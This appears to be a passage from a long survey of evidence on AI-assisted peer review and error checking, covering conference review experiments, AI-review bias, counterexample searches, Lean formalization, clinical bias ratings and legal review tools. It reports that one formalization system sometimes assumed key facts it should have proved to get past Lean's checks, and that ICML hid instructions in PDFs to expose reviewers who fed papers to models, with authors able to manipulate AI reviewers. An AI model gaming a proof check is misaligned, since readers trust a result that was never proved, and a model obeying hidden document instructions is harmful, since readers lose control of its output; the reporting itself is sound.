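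Newer evidence suggests that AI reviews can also be more accurate. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of 124 draft papers with reviews of the same drafts by outside experts paid by a Harvard service. The AI reviews scored higher on every criterion and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Another company's model did most of the judging and may have favored AI-written reviews. However, Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors who did not know which review was which also preferred the AI's in the large majority of cases.

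Earlier comparisons gave more mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in the journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, of 40 cardiology manuscripts, two editors rated AI reviews higher than human ones on five of seven criteria. Differences between models and prompts may explain much of the variation.

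The Harvard service asks its reviewers to help authors revise, and tells them not to focus on whether a paper deserves publication. King and Worthington did not measure whether the revised papers were better. Their result is therefore good evidence for using AI to give feedback but weaker evidence for using it to select papers. Turner (2026) makes the same distinction in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, arguing that the decision to publish still needs an accountable editor and human reviewers the editor trusts.

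### After the review is written

A model can also comment on the review instead of the paper. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) tried this in a randomised experiment for its 2025 conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which used Claude Sonnet 3.5 in five roles. Two copies commented on a review independently, a third merged their comments, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones and a fifth formatted the rest. Automated tests then blocked comments that, for instance, only repeated what the reviewer had written.

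The system checked reviews for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It did not suggest new criticisms. Its comments arrived about an hour after the reviewer submitted the review. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see them, and the reviewer could ignore them.

The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of the conference's 44,831 reviews, and 18,946 of these received comments. Most of the rest were good enough to need none. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Some reviewers revise without comments, so the system accounts for the difference of about 17 points. This comparison slightly overstates the effect because it leaves out the selected reviews that needed no comments. But even if none of those were revised, 22% of all selected reviews would have been.

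Revised reviews were 80 words longer on average. Two AI researchers compared 100 of them with the original versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89 times. All 100 came from reviewers who had taken up most of the suggestions, so the 89% does not describe revisions in general. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviews in the feedback group, possibly because the reviews gave them more to respond to. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

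One exchange shows the limits of this approach. A reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the paper already gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. The new question is more precise, but it is unclear whether the reviewer thought any better of the paper for having answered the old one.

Such corrections were rare in any case. The system could point out a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the paper as proof, so nearly all its comments dealt with vagueness. Reviewers seem to have preferred this. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed some of them for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* and found that they welcomed help with clarity but resisted comments that challenged their authority to judge. The experiment therefore shows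 that a model can get reviewers to write clearer reviews, but not that their verdicts became sounder.

### Many papers and few points of view

Editors consult several reviewers because different people notice different things. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argue that AI reviewers erode this benefit. They generated AI reviews of 60 ICLR papers and scored how similar the reviews were in content and language, with a maximum score of 1. AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. AI reviews of different papers also resembled each other more than human reviews did. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 22% of papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

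The effect was much smaller in reviews that people had submitted. A detector classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. The average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.486 for these reviews and 0.467 for the rest.

Two reviewers who find the same fatal error should write similar reviews, so similarity is not always a fault. Some human disagreement is also noise. Thakkar and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS in which two independent committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers. But good judgment alone does not seem to explain why AI reviewers agree. In the test by Baumann and colleagues, AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores.

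Human scores also predicted the conference's decisions better than AI scores did. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranked the accepted paper higher about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. But this comparison favours humans, because the chairs who made the decisions had read the human reviews and may have trusted them more.

The similarity does more harm when more reviewers rely on the same model. Suppose a reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw, and a model has a 70% chance. If three reviewers work independently, all of them miss the flaw 12.5% of the time. If all three pass on the model's comments, they miss it 30% of the time, even though each reviewer is now more likely to notice it. Adding one AI review to three independent human reviews would bring the figure below 4%. Real reviewers are never fully independent,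 so the true gains and losses would be smaller, but the direction should be the same.

A single labelled AI review, as at AAAI, is therefore less of a threat to diversity than unlabelled AI use by many reviewers. But when the same model reviews every paper at a conference, any kind of research it undervalues still gets the same unfair treatment each time, whereas human prejudices vary from one reviewer to the next.

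### Do AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers?

Models can prefer text written by models, so authors who write with AI might gain an unfair advantage when reviewers use it too. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for this advantage in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a language model had written, and called a text AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%.

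At first, the suspicion that AI-assisted reviews favor AI-assisted papers seemed correct. At ICLR, which scores papers from 1 to 10, AI-assisted reviews scored ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point difference remained after adjusting for research area.

But the papers in the two groups may have differed in quality. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared scores within each of 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. The extra leniency shrank to 0.10 points, with a p-value of 0.058. The test was one-sided, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

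Their explanation is that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers of every kind, and that AI-assisted papers are more often weak. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the papers that a separate human reviewer had scored 3 or lower, and 2.2% of those scored 8 or higher. A small preference for AI-assisted papers may still exist. One analysis found a larger preference among papers of middling quality, where it would matter most, but the comparison within papers did not confirm it.

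The leniency remains after the controls, at about a quarter of a point for ordinary papers. It was much worse in reviews generated entirely by GPT-4o, which gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. A conference that wants scores from a newer model should first check that those scores separate good papers from bad. AAAI avoided the problem by not asking its AI reviewer for a score.

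*Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) confirmed in October 2026 that authors can still manipulate AI reviewers. This is another reason not to let an AI review decide whether a paper is published.

### Reviewers who hand over their judgment

Another objection is that reviewers will stop forming their own opinions. ICML tried to prevent this in 2026 with two policies. The conservative one banned the use of language models in reviewing. The permissive one let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to get a second opinion. They could not ask it for strengths and weaknesses, points to raise, questions for the authors or a draft review.

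In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. About 15% had used a model to identify strengths or weaknesses, and 16% had used one to draft an outline or part of the review. They often blamed their workload or said they did not know which uses were allowed. One said a model may sometimes have influenced them to change their final judgment. However, 83% of reviewers who used a model said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews, but few people would admit that they didn't.

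ICML also ran a randomised trial of the two policies. Among 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random tenth to the ban. Acceptance rates (27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy) and average scores (3.31 and 3.32 out of 6) were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were 7% longer, and area chairs (senior researchers who oversee each paper's reviews) rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length halved that advantage, and it was absent in a second comparison, between reviewers who worked on the same paper under different policies.

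This is reassuring about the policies but less informative about the models, because the ban did not stop people from using them. A detector classed as human-written 59% of the reviews of papers that the organisers had moved to the ban, and 37% of the reviews of papers that stayed under the permissive policy. Because these shares differ by only 22 percentage points, the difference in scores between the two groups would reflect only about a fifth of any effect that AI-written reviews have on scores. By a rough calculation, the results are consistent with AI-written reviews raising a score by as much as a quarter of a point.

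Chairs also use models. Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial AI text in 49% of the reports in which ICLR's chairs explained their 2025 decisions. But the chairs do not seem to be copying a model's verdicts. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide which to accept, it accepted 19%, while the chairs had accepted 47%. For unknown reasons, chairs with AI text in their reports accepted somewhat more papers than other chairs did when the review scores were the same.

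### Rules and their enforcement

ICML let authors insist on the ban for their papers, and they did so for 29% of papers. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive policy and half were happy with either. The chairs did not assign the ban to any reviewer who had asked for the permissive policy, so every reviewer under the ban had agreed to work without a model.

To catch violations, the organisers hid instructions in each PDF for a language model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 reviewers subject to the ban. A person checked every case. Most offenders were reviewing because they had submitted papers themselves, and ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, as a penalty.

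The method made false accusations very unlikely, since the organisers estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one accidental match among some 53,000 reviews. But it caught only people who gave the PDF to a model and pasted in the answer. It flagged 1.5% of reviews under the ban, while in a survey that excluded reviewers already caught, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using a model. Ordinary AI-text detectors catch more but are less reliable. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which such detectors often attributed human reviews to AI when a model had only polished the wording. A conference that punished people based on these detectors could wrongly accuse hundreds.

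Other conferences and journals have drawn the line in different places. Kim and colleagues sort their rules into four groups:

| What reviewers may do with a language model | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The computer-vision conferences CVPR 2026 and ECCV 2026; ICML's conservative policy |
| Edit their own wording | *Nature*; the journal *PNAS*; CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction |
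| Also get help with concepts and background | NeurIPS 2025; ICML's permissive policy |
| No particular use forbidden, but reviewers must disclose it and answer for the result | ICLR 2026; COLM 2026, a conference on language models |

The middle two are the hardest to enforce, because nobody can tell from a finished review whether the model explained a theorem to the reviewer or wrote the criticism of it. Disclosure is less work for the organisers but relies on reviewers being honest. Many respondents to the ICML survey suggested that conferences provide a model themselves and log its use, which would also keep unpublished papers out of public chatbots.

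NeurIPS has built an AI tool for reviewers as part of an experiment at its 2026 conference. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign a participating reviewer to one of three conditions: no assistance, open-ended use of a model with minimal guidance, or use of a model with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing the condition. Both reviewers and authors must consent. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

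The design improves on ICML's trial because it compares ways of using a model, not just policies that people may ignore, and because it will log reviewers' questions and the model's answers. The assignment changes from paper to paper, so the researchers can also compare the same person's reviews with and without help. They still cannot stop reviewers in the unassisted condition from using a chatbot on their own, and the area chairs could give higher ratings to longer, more polished reviews, as raters elsewhere seem to have done.

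*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026), a separate study from the University of Texas at Austin, looks at accuracy more directly. It sets out a comparison of AI-written reviews for factual accuracy and usefulness at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Only the submitting authors see these reviews, and only after they have replied to the human ones, so a mistaken AI review cannot sway a human reviewer or cause a paper to be rejected.

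## Checking proofs, calculations and published findings

A model's second opinion is easiest to use on the questions a referee faces that have right answers, such as whether a column of figures adds up or whether a theorem fails for n = 2, because an expert can often settle an objection in minutes. There is also more to check. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that within days of OpenAI's release of hundreds of AI-written mathematics preprints in October 2026, the company had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs.

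### How to search for errors

1. Restrict the question to errors that someone can verify. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker that looked only for wrong formulas, miscalculations, contradictions and similar mistakes. They told it to ignore novelty, writing quality and the choice of experiments, on which competent readers can disagree indefinitely.
2. Ask for the exact location and the reason. For a theorem, ask for a counterexample, which is a specific case that meets all the theorem's conditions but not its conclusion. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, points out that it takes a few minutes to verify that a lemma fails for n = 2, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.
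3. Run a second pass to remove false alarms. Its instructions should ask how the paper could be right after all. A condition stated ten pages earlier or a convention of the field often explains an apparent error.
4. Verify each remaining flag. An expert redoes the calculation, or confirms that the counterexample really meets every condition. If the argument is too long to check by hand, a formal proof can help.
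5. Contact the authors before announcing anything. They may know of an unstated assumption or a corrected version, and they are usually the people who can fix the paper. Keep a record of the rejected flags too, because without them nobody can work out how often the model is right.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

Checking a model's flags matters most when errors are rare. Suppose 6% of papers contain a major error, and a model catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of sound papers. Out of 1,000 papers, the model flags 48 of the 60 that have a major error and 94 of the 940 sound ones. Only about a third of its 142 flags are correct, although it has classified 89% of the papers correctly.

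Now suppose that a second check is equally accurate and that its errors are independent of the first one's. The result depends on how the two are combined:

| Rule | Papers with errors flagged (of 60) | Sound papers flagged (of 940) | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 48 | 94 | 34% |
| Flag only if both checks object | 38 | 9 | 80% |
| Flag if either check objects | 58 | 179 | 24% |

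Flagging a result only when it fails both checks makes the flags far more reliable, but it misses 22 of the 60 errors instead of 12. A journal with few people to follow up flags would probably accept that. Someone about to use a published formula to build a bridge would do better to investigate every result that fails either check.

A second check by the same model with different instructions is probably not independent of the first. If it confirmed 90% of the real errors but also half of the false alarms, 43 real flags and 47 false ones would remain, so just over half of the flags would still be wrong. A counterexample avoids this problem because once an expert has verified it, it doesn't matter how many models agreed.

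As fewer papers contain major errors, a larger share of the flags will be wrong. If only 1.5% of papers had a major error, even a flag raised by both of two independent checks would be about as likely to be wrong as right.

### When most flags are right

The checker built by Bianchi and colleagues did much better than one in three. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-5 looked for mistakes in a paper. A second copy rechecked each one, removed false alarms and marked the mistakes that might affect the paper's results or mislead a reader. The researchers ran the checker on 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the machine-learning journal TMLR.

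The researchers then examined all 316 flags in 60 of these papers and confirmed 263, giving the checker a precision of 83.2%. To measure its recall, or sensitivity, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of the mistakes overall, ranging from 54% for cross-references to 67% for mathematics.

The high precision is compatible with the arithmetic above because the checker flagged mistakes of any size, which are far more common than major errors. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers and an average of 4.7 per paper, most of them small. When almost every paper contains a wrong sign or a mislabelled table, most flags will be right. The 83% figure is therefore not a good guide to how many of a model's claims about major errors will hold up.

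The checker's labels for serious mistakes were less reliable. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, it marked 76 as potentially substantive and the human reviewers marked 86, but they agreed on only 62. The checker had treated as minor 24 mistakes that the reviewers considered substantive. These counts leave out the 53 false alarms, some of which the checker may have labelled serious.

The researchers reviewed the results themselves and may have been generous to their own system. They also chose the 60 papers from those in which the checker had flagged a potentially substantive mistake, so precision could differ in a random sample. If both rates applied to all papers, the average paper would contain about 3.9 real mistakes that the checker found and 2.6 that it missed. This is a rough estimate, because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

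In one confirmed case, the checker flagged a paper that gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs, when the true figure was about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the right figure must have come from its training. In another confirmed case, it flagged a proof that two graphs with the same summary must have the same nodes. The proof's assumptions guaranteed only that the pooled features of the nodes were the same.

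Bianchi and colleagues also found that flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer papers don't fully explain the rise, which also appeared when the checker processed only the first ten pages. Newer papers may contain more mistakes, or more of the kinds that GPT-5 can detect. The checker's proposed corrections were right for 75.8% of the identified mistakes, so the corrections need as much checking as the flags.

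### Counterexamples in mathematics papers

The 6% in the worked example is close to a rate found in a study of mathematics papers. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes the study in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and four colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from papers on the preprint server arXiv and search for explicit counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and classified its severity.

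| Result of the search | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge case: the intent is clear but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The percentages for major errors correspond to 39 papers in the first group and two of 137 in the second. By a standard calculation, two in 137 is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 5.2%, so the size of the fall is very uncertain. The rise in papers without any counterexample, from 36% to 61%, is based on many more papers and is too large to be chance.

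Gehrunger thinks the most likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Colleagues have said privately that they do this before posting a paper, and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes. But more than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged AI use by then, and Gehrunger also suggests that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an argument that a model wrote. In that case, some errors would remain because the AI that checked the paper missed mistakes made by the AI that wrote it. The mix of papers may also have changed.

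These explanations have opposite implications for anyone relying on the checks, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell them apart. Researchers could plant the same errors in human-written and AI-written papers and see whether the model finds fewer in the AI-written ones. They could also have mathematicians examine a sample of the papers in which the search found nothing.

A search for counterexamples also misses broken proofs of true theorems, since a true theorem has no counterexamples. Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, found an error of this kind by asking ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check a paper he had co-written in 2023. According to the model's output, the proof of Theorem 17 described certain sets incorrectly, but the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had pointed out the same problem a few months earlier.

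Castillo-Ramirez checked a few dozen published papers in familiar research areas. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. Some involved counterexamples to published theorems. This result is encouraging, but with only five cases, the true share of flagged mistakes that are real could still be only about half. Nobody checked how many errors the AI missed in the other papers, and Castillo-Ramirez cautions that finding no mistakes does not certify that a paper is correct. He suggests that journals run an AI check at submission and have referees examine any concrete objections. He also wants each paper to have a public record of reported mistakes and whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them.

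### What current models still miss

To measure missed errors, researchers need papers whose mistakes are already known. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi built the MathErrataBench test from such papers and describes it in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on the team's own language models. The test contains 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, in versions that their authors later corrected. The team listed 717 issues, most of them found through those corrections, and excluded typos and style. An issue counts as serious if fixing it would require an essentially new proof or a much weaker result, or if no fix is known.

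| Model | All 717 issues found | 47 serious issues found | Papers with every listed issue found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 95.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 83.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% | 80.9% | 24.5% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 51.5% | 89.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 21.6% | 53.2% | 6.0% |

The best model is very good at finding serious errors but still misses at least one issue in more than half of the papers. It found every issue and described each one correctly, including its severity, in only 12% of papers. The comparison between models is not quite even, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash ran at a medium reasoning setting and the other three ran at their maximum.

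The test measures only recall. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, including about 2.8 of the 3.6 on the list on average. The other 12 or so matched nothing on the list. Some may be real errors that the authors never noticed and others may be false alarms, but neither affects the score. A mathematician would have to examine all 15. The other models reported between two and seven issues per paper, so part of Astra's lead may come from reporting more.

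Using several models would catch more errors. Together, the 11 models in the test found 645 issues, 90 more than GPT-6 Astra found alone, though combining their reports would also combine their false alarms. No model found the remaining 72 issues.

The average model found 35% of the claims in the text that went further than the mathematics, compared with 50% of the issues in theorems and proofs. In one example, the text stated that convergence was faster than the analysis had proved. Such a claim can mislead readers even if every theorem in the paper is correct.

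### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people or models write mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and established results. The keyword "sorry" marks a missing proof, so a finished project doesn't contain that keyword. The kernel accepts only complete derivations, whereas a model's opinion that a proof is correct may rest on how plausible the proof sounds.

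In *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, Boldt (2026) argues that mathematicians who publish results obtained with language models have a duty to supply a machine-checkable formalization, because the models' proofs often contain subtle mistakes. He acknowledges that formalization does not provide absolute certainty. Language models have found bugs in the Lean kernel and other proof checkers that allow defective proofs to pass as valid. In practice, these bugs are less of a concern than a mismatch between the Lean statement and the theorem the author meant.

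Lean's kernel can check a valid proof of a statement that doesn't match the one in the paper. A formalizer may add a condition, so that the Lean theorem covers only some of the paper's cases. A definition may be subtly different. The conditions may even contradict each other. For example, no number is both greater than 1 and less than 0, so Lean will accept a proof of any claim about such numbers.

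In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how faithfully a system using GPT-5.6 Terra translated 20 papers on mathematical optimization, including their proofs, into Lean. One agent wrote each statement, and another compared it with the original and sent it back if they differed. All 20 projects passed Lean's checks with no missing proofs. Four experts then compared the Lean statements with the papers, two experts per paper, and judged 473 of the 494 items faithful to the original.

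The overall failure rate was 4%, but the 21 unfaithful statements came from just seven of the 20 papers, and in the worst paper a quarter of the items were unfaithful. Part of the risk comes from the proving stage, where the system could add an assumption if it repeatedly failed to prove a statement and judged that one was missing. Sometimes the added assumption was a condition that the paper had left implicit, and the experts accepted it. In one unacceptable case, the system assumed key facts that it should have proved.

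DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, distinguish two requirements for a formal version of a proof. It must adequately represent the original theorem, and it must follow the steps of the original proof. A reader who only wants to use the theorem needs the first. A referee needs both, because a Lean proof that takes a different route shows that the theorem is true without showing that the paper's argument works.

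OpenAI's mathematics release shows that the problem also affects prominent results. About 42% of its main results came with Lean formalizations, and according to Leech and colleagues, four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes a later preprint on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The preprint reports that one estimate needs four additional derivatives in the written paper, while the Lean result it cites uses five. It treats such mismatches as separate from whether the written proof is correct.

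### Comparing the statement with the paper

Comparing statements is much less work than reading formal proofs, and software can make it easier. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a tool that lists each condition of a Lean theorem beside the assumption it represents in the paper. Pointing at a condition highlights the matching phrase, and the tool marks conditions that the paper never states. The author can then approve the statement line by line without reading the Lean proof. For one paper on neural causal models, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result.

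Readers other than the author need a similar check. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, which audits an existing paper and its Lean code by separating two questions. A language model judges whether a Lean statement matches the one in the paper, choosing from a short list of candidates. Ordinary software determines whether the proof is complete, including every result it depends on. This division makes sense because only the matching requires judgment, and the matching is also what a person should check most carefully.

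*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains formal statements of major theorems without their proofs. In the audit instructions, the researchers asked a model to look for subtle errors in the statements and invited it to find a simple proof or a disproof. If a theorem that took experts a long paper to prove has a five-line proof in Lean, the formal statement is probably wrong.

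### Google DeepMind's formal papers

In early December 2026 Google DeepMind published a collection of Lean versions of papers in mathematics and computer science. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) counts 27,939 papers as of December 5 and reports that the technical records list Gemini 4 as one of the models that did the work. Some proofs rely on what the project calls megatheorems, known results that nobody has yet proved in the library, so the system takes them as axioms. The project records these for each paper so that readers can see what a proof depends on.

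In Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, 1,109 records, about 4% of the collection, include a heading for refuted key results, according to 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. These headings do not establish that 1,109 papers are wrong. A notice on the project's website says that the Lean kernel has checked the formalizations, but that their faithfulness to the papers and the accompanying remarks "remain experimental and require human verification". Radar Digital adds that the project's documentation warns against treating a discrepancy as an error in the original paper. The cause may be an implicit assumption, a mathematical convention or a mistake in the AI's translation.

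One of the refutations concerns a paper on Bayesian learning in which some arguments depend on a loss function reaching its minimum. Gemini supplied a function that approaches zero without reaching it, and Lean confirmed the counterexample. The gap affects several theorems, but adding the missing condition repairs them. This would probably count as a minor error or an edge case in Gehrunger's classification, which suggests how misleading a count of refutations alone can be.

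The collection's 1,109 records have gone through the first stages of the error-checking procedure, but not the last two. The records 新智元 examined are labelled "agent-reviewed" and "not-contacted", meaning that an AI agent had reviewed the formalization and nobody had yet contacted the paper's authors. Someone searching for a mathematician's work could therefore find an AI's refutation of it before the mathematician has had a chance to reply. The records are best treated as possible errors that still need checking. Experts could estimate how many of the refutations hold by checking a random sample.

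### Judging bias in clinical trials

Counterexamples can rarely disprove published findings outside mathematics, and a flaw in a study's design is harder to verify than a wrong formula. People who combine the results of many clinical trials first rate each trial's risk of bias, which is the chance that its design or reporting distorted the result. They check, for instance, whether researchers assigned patients to groups properly and reported every outcome they had planned to measure.

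*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from spring 2025 on this task. The models rated 200 published trials, and the researchers used kappa to measure how closely their answers agreed with the ratings in published reviews. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Half the trials had review ratings from an older questionnaire, RoB 1, and half from its successor, RoB 2.

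The models' agreement with human reviewers was fair on the risk-of-bias tool RoB 1 (kappa 0.27 to 0.39), but on its successor, RoB 2, it was so low that it could be chance (0.06 to 0.13). The models were much stricter than the reviewers on RoB 2, and most of them found at least some concern in the majority of trials. Human reviewers agreed with only 38% of ChatGPT o3's high-risk ratings.

However, Nyrhi and colleagues note that trained human reviewers typically reach a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.20 with each other on RoB 2. Even a perfect assessor would often disagree with such an unstable reference standard, so the low scores do not show how much of the disagreement comes from model error. The models' ratings were also only partly repeatable, with a kappa between 0.34 and 0.52 when a second researcher repeated the RoB 2 ratings with the same model.

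Missing documents explain some of the difficulty. To judge whether researchers left out an unfavourable outcome, an assessor must compare the article with the trial's original plan. The models could not retrieve publicly available plans, even when they had identified the right registration number. But when Nyrhi and colleagues replaced the models' ratings for that part of the questionnaire with human ones, overall agreement on RoB 2 hardly improved, which suggests that excessive strictness was the larger problem.

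Nyrhi and colleagues conclude that models should not rate trials on their own but might help to sort them or serve as a supervised second assessor. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may do better. The study did not test whether reviewers make better ratings with a model's help, so the case for using one as a second assessor still depends on whether a person can quickly check the problems it flags. A review team can make checking easier by uploading the trial's plan with the article and requiring the model to quote the passage behind each problem. If the model flags a change in the trial's main outcome, for example, a reviewer can compare the two documents.

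## Checking legal work and software

The value of a model's objection depends partly on how easy it is to check. A programmer can often check one by running the code, but a lawyer usually has to read the sources because there is no equivalent test for a legal argument.

### Drafting with a model

Most trials in law have tested models as drafting aids rather than as second opinions. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised one, in which GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

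Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools on 127 law students. One was o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering. The other was Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. The six tasks included a client email, a legal memo, a persuasive letter, an analysis of a complaint and a non-disclosure agreement. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine, each student did two tasks with each tool and two without AI. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the detailed results:

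| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, on four of six tasks | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Time saved, on five of six tasks | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Invented facts or sources, all assignments | 11 | 3 |

If every student finished every task, students used each tool on about 254 assignments. That makes roughly four fabrications per 100 assignments with o1-preview and one with Vincent AI, which is about as many as students produced without AI.

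Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also deepened the analysis in three tasks. The evidence on accuracy, which matters most in a second opinion, was mixed, except for o1-preview on a task that confined students to a single document, the complaint.

A later trial at Minnesota came closer to testing a second opinion because students used a model on a finished draft. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes how about 100 students wrote a memo without AI and then had 20 minutes to revise it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that weaker memos often improved, while some of the stronger ones got worse.

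The study's design weakens this apparent warning to good lawyers. Everyone revised with AI, so nobody knows how the memos would have changed without it. Grades also depend partly on luck, so a memo with a lucky high first grade will tend to get a lower second one even if the revision did no harm. The 20-minute limit may also have made the revisions worse. A lawyer can still guard against the risk by keeping the original and accepting the model's changes one at a time.

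### A checker that quotes the file

The best evidence on checking legal work comes from debt cases in California. Fewer than 9% of people sued for debt there respond, and when they don't, the court can rule for the plaintiff by default. Court staff then have to find any errors themselves, because no one on the other side points them out. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, audited 100 cases in which one court had granted a default judgment. Four cases had defects that should have prevented the judgment altogether, four should have ended in a smaller award, and 37 needed an amended filing before judgment.

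The team then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to check each legal requirement. The model first picks out relevant quotes and tables from the case file. Ordinary software looks for each one in the original and discards any it can't find. After this check, the model writes a recommendation with links to the highlighted passages.

Sixty-six law students reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant, after 80 minutes of training. The assistant raised average accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 26%. Results for five of the seven requirements show where it helped:

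| Requirement | Unaided students | Assistant alone | Assisted students | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the time limit | 78% | 86% | 88% | 33% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 86% | 89% | 91% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 87% | 92% | 92% | 19% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 90% | 23% |

The biggest gains came on the payment date and the balance, where an unaided student has to search a file of about 55 pages for one fact. Once the assistant has found the page, confirming the fact takes seconds. The assistant saved less time on tracing who has owned the debt, which requires more reasoning. On six of the seven requirements, assisted students matched the assistant or beat it by only a point or two, whereas the kidney doctors fell well short of GPT-5.

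Assisted students still rejected many valid claims. When they reported a problem with the payment date, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 42% for unaided students. They also caught slightly fewer defects in addresses and balances, with a difference of at most two cases on each. The students were new to the work, but they had a checklist and ten minutes per case, whereas court staff may have as little as four minutes. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study in the court.

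### Judges who decide first

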